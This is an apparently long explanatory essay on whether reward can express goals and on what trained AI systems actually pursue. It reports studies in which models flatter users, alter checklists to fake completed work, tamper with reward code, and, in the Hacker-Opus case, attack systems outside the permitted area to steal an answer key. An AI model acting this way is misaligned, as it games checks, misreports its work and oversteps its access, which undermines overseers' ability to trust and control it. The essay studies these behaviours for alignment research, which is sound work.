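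A robot rarely finds the best policy, so its reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies in the right order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a grid with a goal and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that never leaves the start from one that walks into the fire, but the designer would presumably care about the difference.

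### The axiom about time

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. Suppose an evening has a utility of 0 at the start, 3 after dinner, 2 after an argument and 6 after the reconciliation. The rewards are 3, −1 and 4, which add up to 6, the utility of the whole evening.

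Any goal with a utility function can be written as a reward if the reward is allowed to depend on everything that has happened so far. But computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get a reward of this kind, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

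Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A be the history in which t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires every step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two futures may therefore shrink the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. (The original axiom uses only preferences between lotteries, but this is what it amounts to once there is a utility function.) If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes

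u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is a sum of discounted rewards in which u(t) is the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount function represent them this way. The discount may vary from step to step, so their version of the hypothesis is more general than the usual one with a fixed γ.

The axiom rules out goals for which an earlier event changes which later event is better. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it. Bringing coffee is better than doing nothing after a request, but worse without one. Because the request reverses the preference between the same two futures, no discounts between 0 and 1 can satisfy the equation.

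### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel and colleagues had already found a small example of such a goal. In a simple version, an agent passes through a left room and then a right room, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer accepts only the policies that press different buttons in the two rooms. Suppose buttons 1 and 2 earn rewards of a and b in the left room, and c and d in the right.

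| Left room | Right room | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Button 2 | a + d | Yes |
| Button 2 | Button 1 | b + c | Yes |
| Button 1 | Button 1 | a + c | No |
| Button 2 | Button 2 | b + d | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest total, the unacceptable ones must tie with them. Discounting only multiplies c and d by the same factor, so the argument still holds.

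Another fairly ordinary goal that a reward cannot express is "always move in the same direction", if the agent may choose the direction. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, a reward could express only some of these sets, and the fraction it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

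They also give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The designer may therefore need to know the agent's environment before choosing its reward.

### What more memory can restore

The two-room problem disappears if the agent's state in the right room records which button it pressed in the left one. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other button, so the acceptable policies earn 1 and the others earn 0. Likewise, the coffee robot only needs to remember whether a request is outstanding.

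*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general way to add such memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and bases the reward on its current state as well as the latest step. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent finds gold or platinum but gets its reward only when it reaches the marketplace. The machine's state records which metal the agent found, and the reward is 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum.

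*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares ways to specify goals, confirms that reward machines can express the two-room ranking. But reward machines have finite memory, so they cannot count without limit. For example, no reward machine could check that a robot had made exactly as many deliveries as it had received orders if the number of orders had no upper limit.

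Memory can also restore ordinary risk aversion. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward. If it starts with nothing, it prefers a certain 5 (√5 ≈ 2.24) to a 50% chance of 11 (0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66). If it already has 100, it prefers the gamble, which now has an expected utility of 10.27, against 10.25 for the certain 5. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot produce this switch, because the state and the available actions are the same both times.

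Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, one reward's total must equal a positive number times the other's, plus a constant. So a designer cannot replace a Markov reward with another whose total is the square root or logarithm of the first. But if the state includes the agent's running total, the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of that total.

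Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only by adding them up with fixed weights. Suppose an agent needs both food and water, and its designer cares about whichever it has less of. If the designer means the smaller amount in each actual history, the goal is a utility function over histories, so a reward with memory can express it. But if the designer means the smaller of the two *expected* amounts, memory does not help, because expected utility can never rate a coin flip above both of its outcomes, as this goal does. A coin flip between 10 units of food and 10 units of water has expected amounts of 5 each, so it scores 5, although each outcome alone scores 0.

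Limits on expected risk cause the same problem. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible but accepts an average risk of death of at most 1%.

| Option | Expected food | Risk of death | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 2% | No |
| Bushes | 4 | 1% | Yes |
| Half open field, half home | 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Half bushes, half home | 2 | 0.5% | Yes |

The forager prefers the bushes to the field, but if we mix each with the same 50% chance of staying safely at home, it prefers the mixture containing the field. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can also violate continuity.

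These preferences can't be written as a reward, however much memory is added, but they have no utility function either. The same is true of the usual choices in Allais's puzzle if the outcomes are only amounts of money. So reward is less expressive than utility only when it has to ignore the past. If reward can depend on the whole history, the two can express the same preferences between histories.

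Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what an agent could do, such as "You should always be able to return to the start", which does not require the agent to go back. Two robots might take the same route, but if a door locks behind one of them and leaves it no way back, only the other meets the goal. A designer who knows the environment completely can use a reward to penalise every state from which there is no way back, but no single reward expresses this goal in every environment. A utility function over histories has the same difficulty, because the robots' histories are identical. To distinguish them, the designer would have to include what each robot could have done in the description of the outcome.

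### Different rewards for the same goal

When a goal can be written as a reward, usually more than one reward will work, and some are much easier to learn from. In a task with three states (a start, a halfway point and a finish), suppose each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the finish ends the task. The best policy is to go straight to the finish, but a learner can't tell from these rewards that it is making progress until it first gets there.

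The designer might add a bonus of 3 for moving from the start to the halfway point, to help the agent along. But then the agent can earn 2 − 1 = 1 point per round by going to the halfway point and back, so it does best by never finishing. Similarly, in 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

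Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the three-state example, let γ be 1, and let the potentials be −2 at the start, −1 halfway and 0 at the finish.

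| Move | Original reward | With the simple bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Start to halfway | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Halfway back to start | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Halfway to finish | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent now loses 2 points each time it goes round in a circle, the same as under the original reward, because it loses on the way back any added points it gained on the way out. The additions total Φ(finish) − Φ(start) = 2 over any route from the start to the finish, so the ranking of these routes does not change. The same holds with discounting, and Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

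The potentials in this example are the true values of the states under the original reward. In slides about the paper, Klassen (2016) notes that this choice makes the new value of every state 0, which makes learning easy. The agent can then choose the right move from the next reward alone. Designers do not know the true values in advance, but they can use a rough estimate, such as one based on the distance to the goal.

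*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that changing a learner's initial values can replace the extra reward. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, while another receives only the original reward but begins with each state's potential added to its stored values for actions there. Given the same experiences, both learners change their values by the same amounts. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between those values, as most learners do.

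An observer who saw only the agents' behaviour could not tell which of them was receiving the extra reward. This complicates inferring an agent's goal from its reward signal, since part of the signal may only be a hint about how to reach the goal.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but a learner with limited time or foresight may never find it. In the three-state problem, an agent that looks only one step ahead sees a reward of −1 for every move, so the original reward gives it no reason to leave the start. With the shaped reward, it goes straight to the finish. If the designer wants this agent to finish quickly, the shaped reward is a better one to give it than the original, even though the original is the designer's own measure of success.

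In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent receives. They tried many rewards and compared how much fitness the agents achieved over their lifetimes.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes. Fitness counted only the food it ate, and in one condition no food appeared until halfway through its life. The best reward function the researchers found also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, so it had already learned how to open them by the time food appeared. An agent rewarded only for food would have learned nothing during the first half of its life.

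This suggests how curiosity or play could be rewarding to an animal without being immediately useful. Abel and colleagues say reward can both define a task and provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. The hypothesis is about defining the task, while the box experiment shows that helping an agent learn it well may require a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

### Expectations in place of reward

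Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to explain behavior without reward. In this theory, an agent's prior expectations about what it will sense serve as its goals, and it acts to make them come true. For example, an animal that expects to be warm will move out of the cold.

We can translate a reward r(o) for each outcome o into a prior probability by the formula

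P(o) = e^r(o) / (sum of e^r over all outcomes)

Taking logarithms gives ln P(o) = r(o) − c, so the log-prior is the reward shifted by a constant. If warmth has a reward of 2 and cold a reward of 0, the agent expects warmth with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%, and cold with probability of about 12%. The two log-priors differ by 2, as do the rewards.

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Jean Daunizeau and Stefan Kiebel applied the theory to the mountain-car problem, a standard test. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to its target, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They trained an agent in an altered environment whose forces carried it to the target, and it learned to expect that kind of movement. Back in the ordinary valley, it acted to fulfil its expectations and reached the target. They concluded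 that they did not need the notions of reward, value or utility.

Critics object that this merely renames reward. The experimenters chose the target and built the training environment around it, so the agent's expectations contained their goal. The formula above also converts any reward into a prior, and any prior without zero probabilities back into a reward. The criticism seems right as far as expressing preferences goes.

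But later versions of active inference favour plans from which the agent expects to gain information, as well as plans with a high expected log-prior. For an agent that will observe the outcome clearly, the two parts together measure how closely a plan's outcome probabilities match the prior. A plan that makes warmth 88% likely matches perfectly, so this agent would choose it over one that guarantees warmth, whereas a reward maximiser would choose the guarantee.

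The mismatch is small if the prior puts nearly all its probability on the preferred outcome. But an agent that prefers a gamble to a sure thing because the gamble matches its expectations violates the independence axiom, so no reward on outcomes can represent its preferences. The full theory therefore differs from reward maximisation, though we may doubt that it improves on it when the agent has nothing useful to learn.

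### Where the reward comes from

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field. The other two are that researchers should model environments more carefully than agents, and that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. They want to drop those two but keep the reward hypothesis with qualifications. They say it was meant to organise research and hardly counts as a dogma.

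Their main qualification is that a reward requires completeness: it has to place a walk on the beach and a breakfast on one scale, even if a person has no view about how the two compare. The same problem arises for Thornley's agent, which cannot rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album. A designer who writes a reward for such an agent gives it preferences it did not have.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that living things violate two of the axioms. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. That seems true, but it concerns comparisons between species, and a grasshopper could still have complete preferences about its own future.

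Their argument about independence bears more directly on what motivates an individual. Temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon think an organism's drives work more like constraints to satisfy than quantities to maximise. The forager's 1% limit shows how a constraint can violate independence. But that example limits *average* risk, whereas an animal dies when its actual temperature gets too high. A utility function can give any history containing a fatal temperature a very low score without violating an axiom. To show that animals violate independence in this way, researchers would have to find that the animals keep their average risk below a limit.

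Hamidi and Deacon also ask where rewards come from. The theorems don't answer this because they take preferences as given. In AI, an engineer usually supplies the reward. Homeostatic theories derive an animal's reward from its body's set points, but the set points then need explaining. Hamidi and Deacon trace them to evolution and suggest that a similar process of variation and selection within the brain might produce new reward functions during an animal's life. This last idea is speculative, since the work they cite mostly offers possible mechanisms.

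They call survival and replication an organism's terminal goal, and the regulation of things like temperature its instrumental goals. This gets the order wrong for most animals, since a cold mouse seeks warmth for its own sake, whether or not it has any idea of leaving descendants. Evolution favoured survival and replication, and it made warmth rewarding to the mouse. In the box experiment, the process that selected the reward likewise favoured something other than opening boxes, but gave the agent a reward for opening them.

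## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

Even when designers have found a reward that expresses their goal, they do not know what a system trained on it will pursue. The system may pursue the reward itself, or something that accompanied reward during training, which may or may not be the designers' goal. Or it may have no stable goal, only habits that earned reward in the situations it encountered.

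These systems can behave identically during training. Researchers tell them apart afterwards by separating the reward from the task, or by asking for the same choice in different words.

| What the system pursues | The rewarded object moves | Reward is available without the task | Someone rewords a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Follows the object, if it can tell that the reward moved too | Takes the reward | Chooses the same |
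| Something that accompanied reward | Goes wherever that thing now is | Has no desire to take it for its own sake | Chooses the same |
| Nothing stable | Depends on which habits the new situation triggers | Depends on the situation | May choose differently |

### A coin that moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

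This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for a different goal. The reward was not at fault, since it was given only for getting coins. But in training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, rather than because it had any interest in coins.

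Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of error in other games. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers instead provided two keys for every chest, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. Keys had been a means to reward in training, and the agent now pursued them much as if they were a terminal goal.

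Such an agent might be malfunctioning rather than pursuing the wrong goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. They tried this on example paths in a small grid. They calculated that a path to the goal's former location was over 99.9% likely to be goal-directed. The figure was about 7% for the path of an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The test is a more precise version of the idea that a chess program has goals because describing them helps us predict its moves.

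The CoinRun agent also contained two substitutes for the coin. Its training method, PPO, trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates the value of each situation. In 950 images from the game, the critic gave the end of the level a high value, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it would have stopped there or come back. But the agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Byrnes's planner could not behave this way, because it chooses by its value estimates, whereas a PPO agent uses the critic only during training.

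More varied training largely fixes the misgeneralisation, which fell greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

CoinRun is good evidence that a correct reward can fail to produce the intended goal, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained system would seek reward itself. The agent saw only the game screen and never received its reward as an input, so it could not have tracked its reward as Gwern's slot-machine network did.

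### Reward hacking

Language models are a better test, because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Developers now reward them for tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader checks the result. This often leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way the designer did not intend. For example, it may write a program that outputs the exact answers to the grader's tests instead of solving the problem.

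In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether training a model to cheat in small ways would lead it to tamper with its reward. They first rewarded the model for flattering users, then for more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Finally, they gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, though it had not been directly trained to do so. A model without the earlier training never changed it.

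Turner cites this result in his own favour. He had argued that reward shapes an agent without becoming what it wants, and readers began to ask him whether reward hacking had proved him wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours:

- **Specification gaming** is finding an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, such as copying the expected answers into a program.
- **Reward optimisation** is trying to raise the reward for its own sake, such as rewriting the reward code so that it always returns the largest possible number.

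Turner says almost everything people have observed is specification gaming, whereas his claim was about reward optimisation. He doesn't think a model's written reasoning settles the matter either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AIs reason in the text it has read, or wanting reward as a means to something else. The remark counts against his claim only if the model wants reward for its own sake.

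The distinction is sound, but it makes Turner's claim difficult to test, because a system that wanted reward would also game its tests whenever that was the easiest way to score. Turner has therefore said what evidence would prove him wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a system would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time in a variety of settings. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, not just find unintended solutions.

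He still predicts that this will not happen spontaneously, though he considers it more likely than he did in 2022. One reason for the change is that models read that clever AIs try to get reward, and may come to act that way. Preliminary experiments give this some support. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave a model further training on documents about the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to hack rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations of hacking, but the model hacked more or less often afterwards depending on what they said.

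### Why training might favour reward-seekers

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that we should take reward-seeking seriously because of what training selects for. He describes three kinds of motivation that could all produce the highest-scoring behaviour. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, such as being the model the developer deploys. A schemer has some other long-term aim and seeks reward only as a means to it. The third kind is a patchwork of separate motives that together happen to score well.

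Since all three can score equally well, the outcome depends on which one training is more likely to produce. Mallen thinks a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage over a patchwork. Suppose a developer uses 80 kinds of task and runs each one 100 times. At most 100 runs can reinforce a trick that works in only one kind of task, but all 8,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward. A schemer also has a single goal that applies everywhere, but it needs an extra step of reasoning about why to seek reward now. Mallen suggests that this step might fade if the schemer never has a reason to act differently during training.

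The argument assumes that what a model learns in one task carries over to others. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that models these dynamics mathematically, states this assumption explicitly. It adds that thinking about reward may help a model discover good strategies even if it is ineffective at first, so this habit could improve faster than competing habits.

Varied training worked in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the right-hand end of the level. But it cannot separate reward from itself, so if a system can represent reward, or the grader's approval, training on many different tasks might remove every other candidate goal and leave that one.

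Mallen doesn't claim this will happen, and a patchwork may be more likely than his argument suggests. Training makes small changes to a model that already has many habits, rather than comparing all possible motivations and picking the best. It might stop well before a single goal has replaced those habits.

He proposes what he calls an honest test for reward-seeking, in which the developer truthfully offers an AI full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward) should set its reward to the maximum, since it would have no reason to worry that the developer might then refuse to deploy it. The test resembles offering the trash robot its button, except that a language model may suspect a trick. Training a model to pass the test may only teach it to distrust such offers.

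Such training could also produce what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, which would give up reward now if that made it more likely to stay in use. It would pass the honest test for the same reason a well-behaved system would, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

### A model trained on tasks it could cheat

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible imitation of what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

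The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, went well beyond cheating on its training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it attacked systems outside the permitted area to steal an answer key, even after describing one of its targets as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But when a test had no clear grader, or offered no way to score better by misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current episode.

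Hacker-Opus made unauthorised attacks in all of Qi and colleagues' simulations of recent real incidents. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack, so the additional training was very probably responsible. Fixed habits explain the results poorly, because Hacker-Opus carried out long sequences of new actions that all led to a high score. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents.

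This is the strongest evidence so far against Turner's prediction, but it doesn't clearly refute it. The researchers deliberately chose environments where cheating was rewarded, and a model can be willing to tamper without reliably preferring reward to the task. Hacker-Opus may want to satisfy graders rather than receive reward. In that case, like the CoinRun agent, it pursues something that accompanied reward, though satisfying graders is a far more general goal than reaching the right-hand end of a level.

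Redwood Research describes a situation that would distinguish these two goals. A bug lets a model overwrite the number that the training algorithm actually uses, but the model's program still fails the tests and the recorded score stays low. A model that wants reward in the strict sense should exploit the bug, while one that wants to pass the tests or look good to the grader has no reason to.

The difference might matter little in practice when a grader is present, since both models would cheat. It would matter more in ordinary use, where a model may have to guess whether anyone is grading it. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen calls the misalignment of current models "somewhat incoherent", but thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

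### Utilities fitted to choices

Another way to find out what a model pursues is to ask what it prefers and see whether a utility function fits the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and calculated how often the model preferred each outcome.

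They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for the fact that the answers vary. The formula for the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have averages of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose A over B with probability Φ(1), or about 84%, and B over C equally often. It should choose A over C with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. If it usually chose C over A, no set of averages could fit its answers. Researchers can therefore test the claim that a model has a utility function by fitting the averages and variances to some of its choices and checking how well they predict others.

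Larger and more capable models had clearer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the pizza customer's, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

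Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that the models used these preferences. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities fairly well from the models' internal activity. But as with the dopamine recordings, this activity may match the preferences without producing them.

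Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers estimated that the model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for one, saving one life there has the same utility as saving ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly, and it is not obvious that the forced choices reveal its real values and the denial does not.

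### The same choice in other words

Averaging over the two orders of the options can hide an inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all outcomes, although its answers would not depend on the outcomes. The method therefore records some effects of wording as weak preferences.

Wording can affect a choice far more than the order of the options does. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vote in which a voter's own interest may conflict with the group's. The experimenters presented it to 82 models in two logically equivalent versions, 20 times each. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with one version and 68.8% with the other. No utility function over the outcomes of the vote can produce this difference, because the outcomes are the same. People are also sensitive to framing, so the result doesn't show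 that the models have no preferences. It does show that their answers to one set of questions may be a poor guide to their answers to another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences from *Utility Engineering* extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times.

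Each outcome and comparison statement has a curve of seven numbers showing how often the model chose each version. In a coherent model, the curve should never fall as the outcome improves. The table shows how many of the 3,000 curves passed this test for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
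| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than Mini. This conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale, though three related models are a small sample.

A single different answer out of 20 can make a curve fall, so some failures of the test may reflect only a little noise. But a model that always chose the comparison statement would pass, even if it ignored the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that the fitted utilities describe a settled set of values, but they do not show that the models' answers are random. The effect of reasoning suggests that a model may partly work out its preferences while answering.

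### Stipulated pain and pleasure

The utility experiments concern states of the world. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested whether language models would give something up to avoid pain. They borrowed the idea from animal research, where if an animal accepts more discomfort for better food, that is some evidence that it weighs the two against each other.

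Researchers told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise points, with each number earning that many points. Without further conditions, every model chose 3 in all 50 trials. They then added that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a separate version, they said choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

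On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once the pain passed a threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each additional unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. At a pain level where it chose 3 half the time, one more unit would reduce that to about 6% of the time. For GPT-4o, the same step would reduce it to about 17%.

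Other models made no such trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very sensitive to pain, it always chose points over pleasure. A simple aversion to pain would not explain some of the other results. When the pain was "excruciating", Command R+ went back to choosing 3. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of trials with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain.

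Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models may represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, and say that their experiment is not a litmus test for sentience. That seems right, because the language model receives only a sentence about pain, whereas a rat in a conditioning experiment receives a shock that sends a signal through its nerves. Choosing 3 causes no injury or aversive signal and doesn't change the model's weights. The model might be predicting what a person would choose, or following a learned rule about avoiding harm.

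Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, as it played the same game. The model almost always avoided option 3 when it came with pain, however intense. They could distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly using activity in the model's earliest layers. But a program that only counted words also did well, as expected, since one set of prompts contained the word "pain" and the other "pleasure".

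They then took the difference between the model's average activity for pleasure and for pain, and added multiples of it to the model's activity while it was choosing. This shifted the balance between 2 and 3, with the largest effect in the 15th of the model's 42 layers. This result is better evidence than the word counts because it shows that the model can use this difference to choose, not just that the model contains it.

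However, the prompts always linked pleasure with 2 and pain with 3, so the difference between them might represent which number the additional sentence mentioned rather than pleasure or pain. To test this, Bianco and Shiller could swap the numbers in half of the prompts. If the signal represents pleasure and pain, adding it should push the model towards whichever number brings pleasure.

### From choosing to working

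None of these choices requires effort from the model. Animal researchers often test motivation by making the animal work for a reward, for example by requiring rats to press a lever several times for dopamine stimulation.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, devised a comparable test for language models. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' stated preferences were consistent by this measure.

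The researchers then gave each model a competitive writing task: an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models, which did not see the promise of funding, judged which piece was better.

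| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome it preferred made no reliable difference to its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the model to make an effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could have written better and the judges could have noticed. The models did respond to the promised outcome when winning would fund something harmful, because they wrote worse in that case. That effect may come from training against helping with harmful projects rather than from the model's own ranking of outcomes.

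The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. Even in people, preferences do not always affect the quality of work. A surgeon may like one patient much more than another and still operate equally well on both. So the result shows only that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highly, and does not rule out that the models have preferences.

Hacker-Opus's behavior is better evidence of motivation than any of the fitted utilities, although nobody asked the model to rank outcomes. It overcame a series of obstacles to get a high score, and it behaved well when there was no score to gain.

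## Building goal-directed AI with and without a hand-coded utility function

A developer can write an AI's goal as a function, have the AI learn the goal from people, or train it to behave well without stating a goal. How each design fails depends on who supplies the goal and on whether the AI can interfere with the signal that represents it.

### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried that a super-intelligent machine would search them for loopholes. In his design, engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire this recogniser into a more intelligent machine, which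 gets a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.

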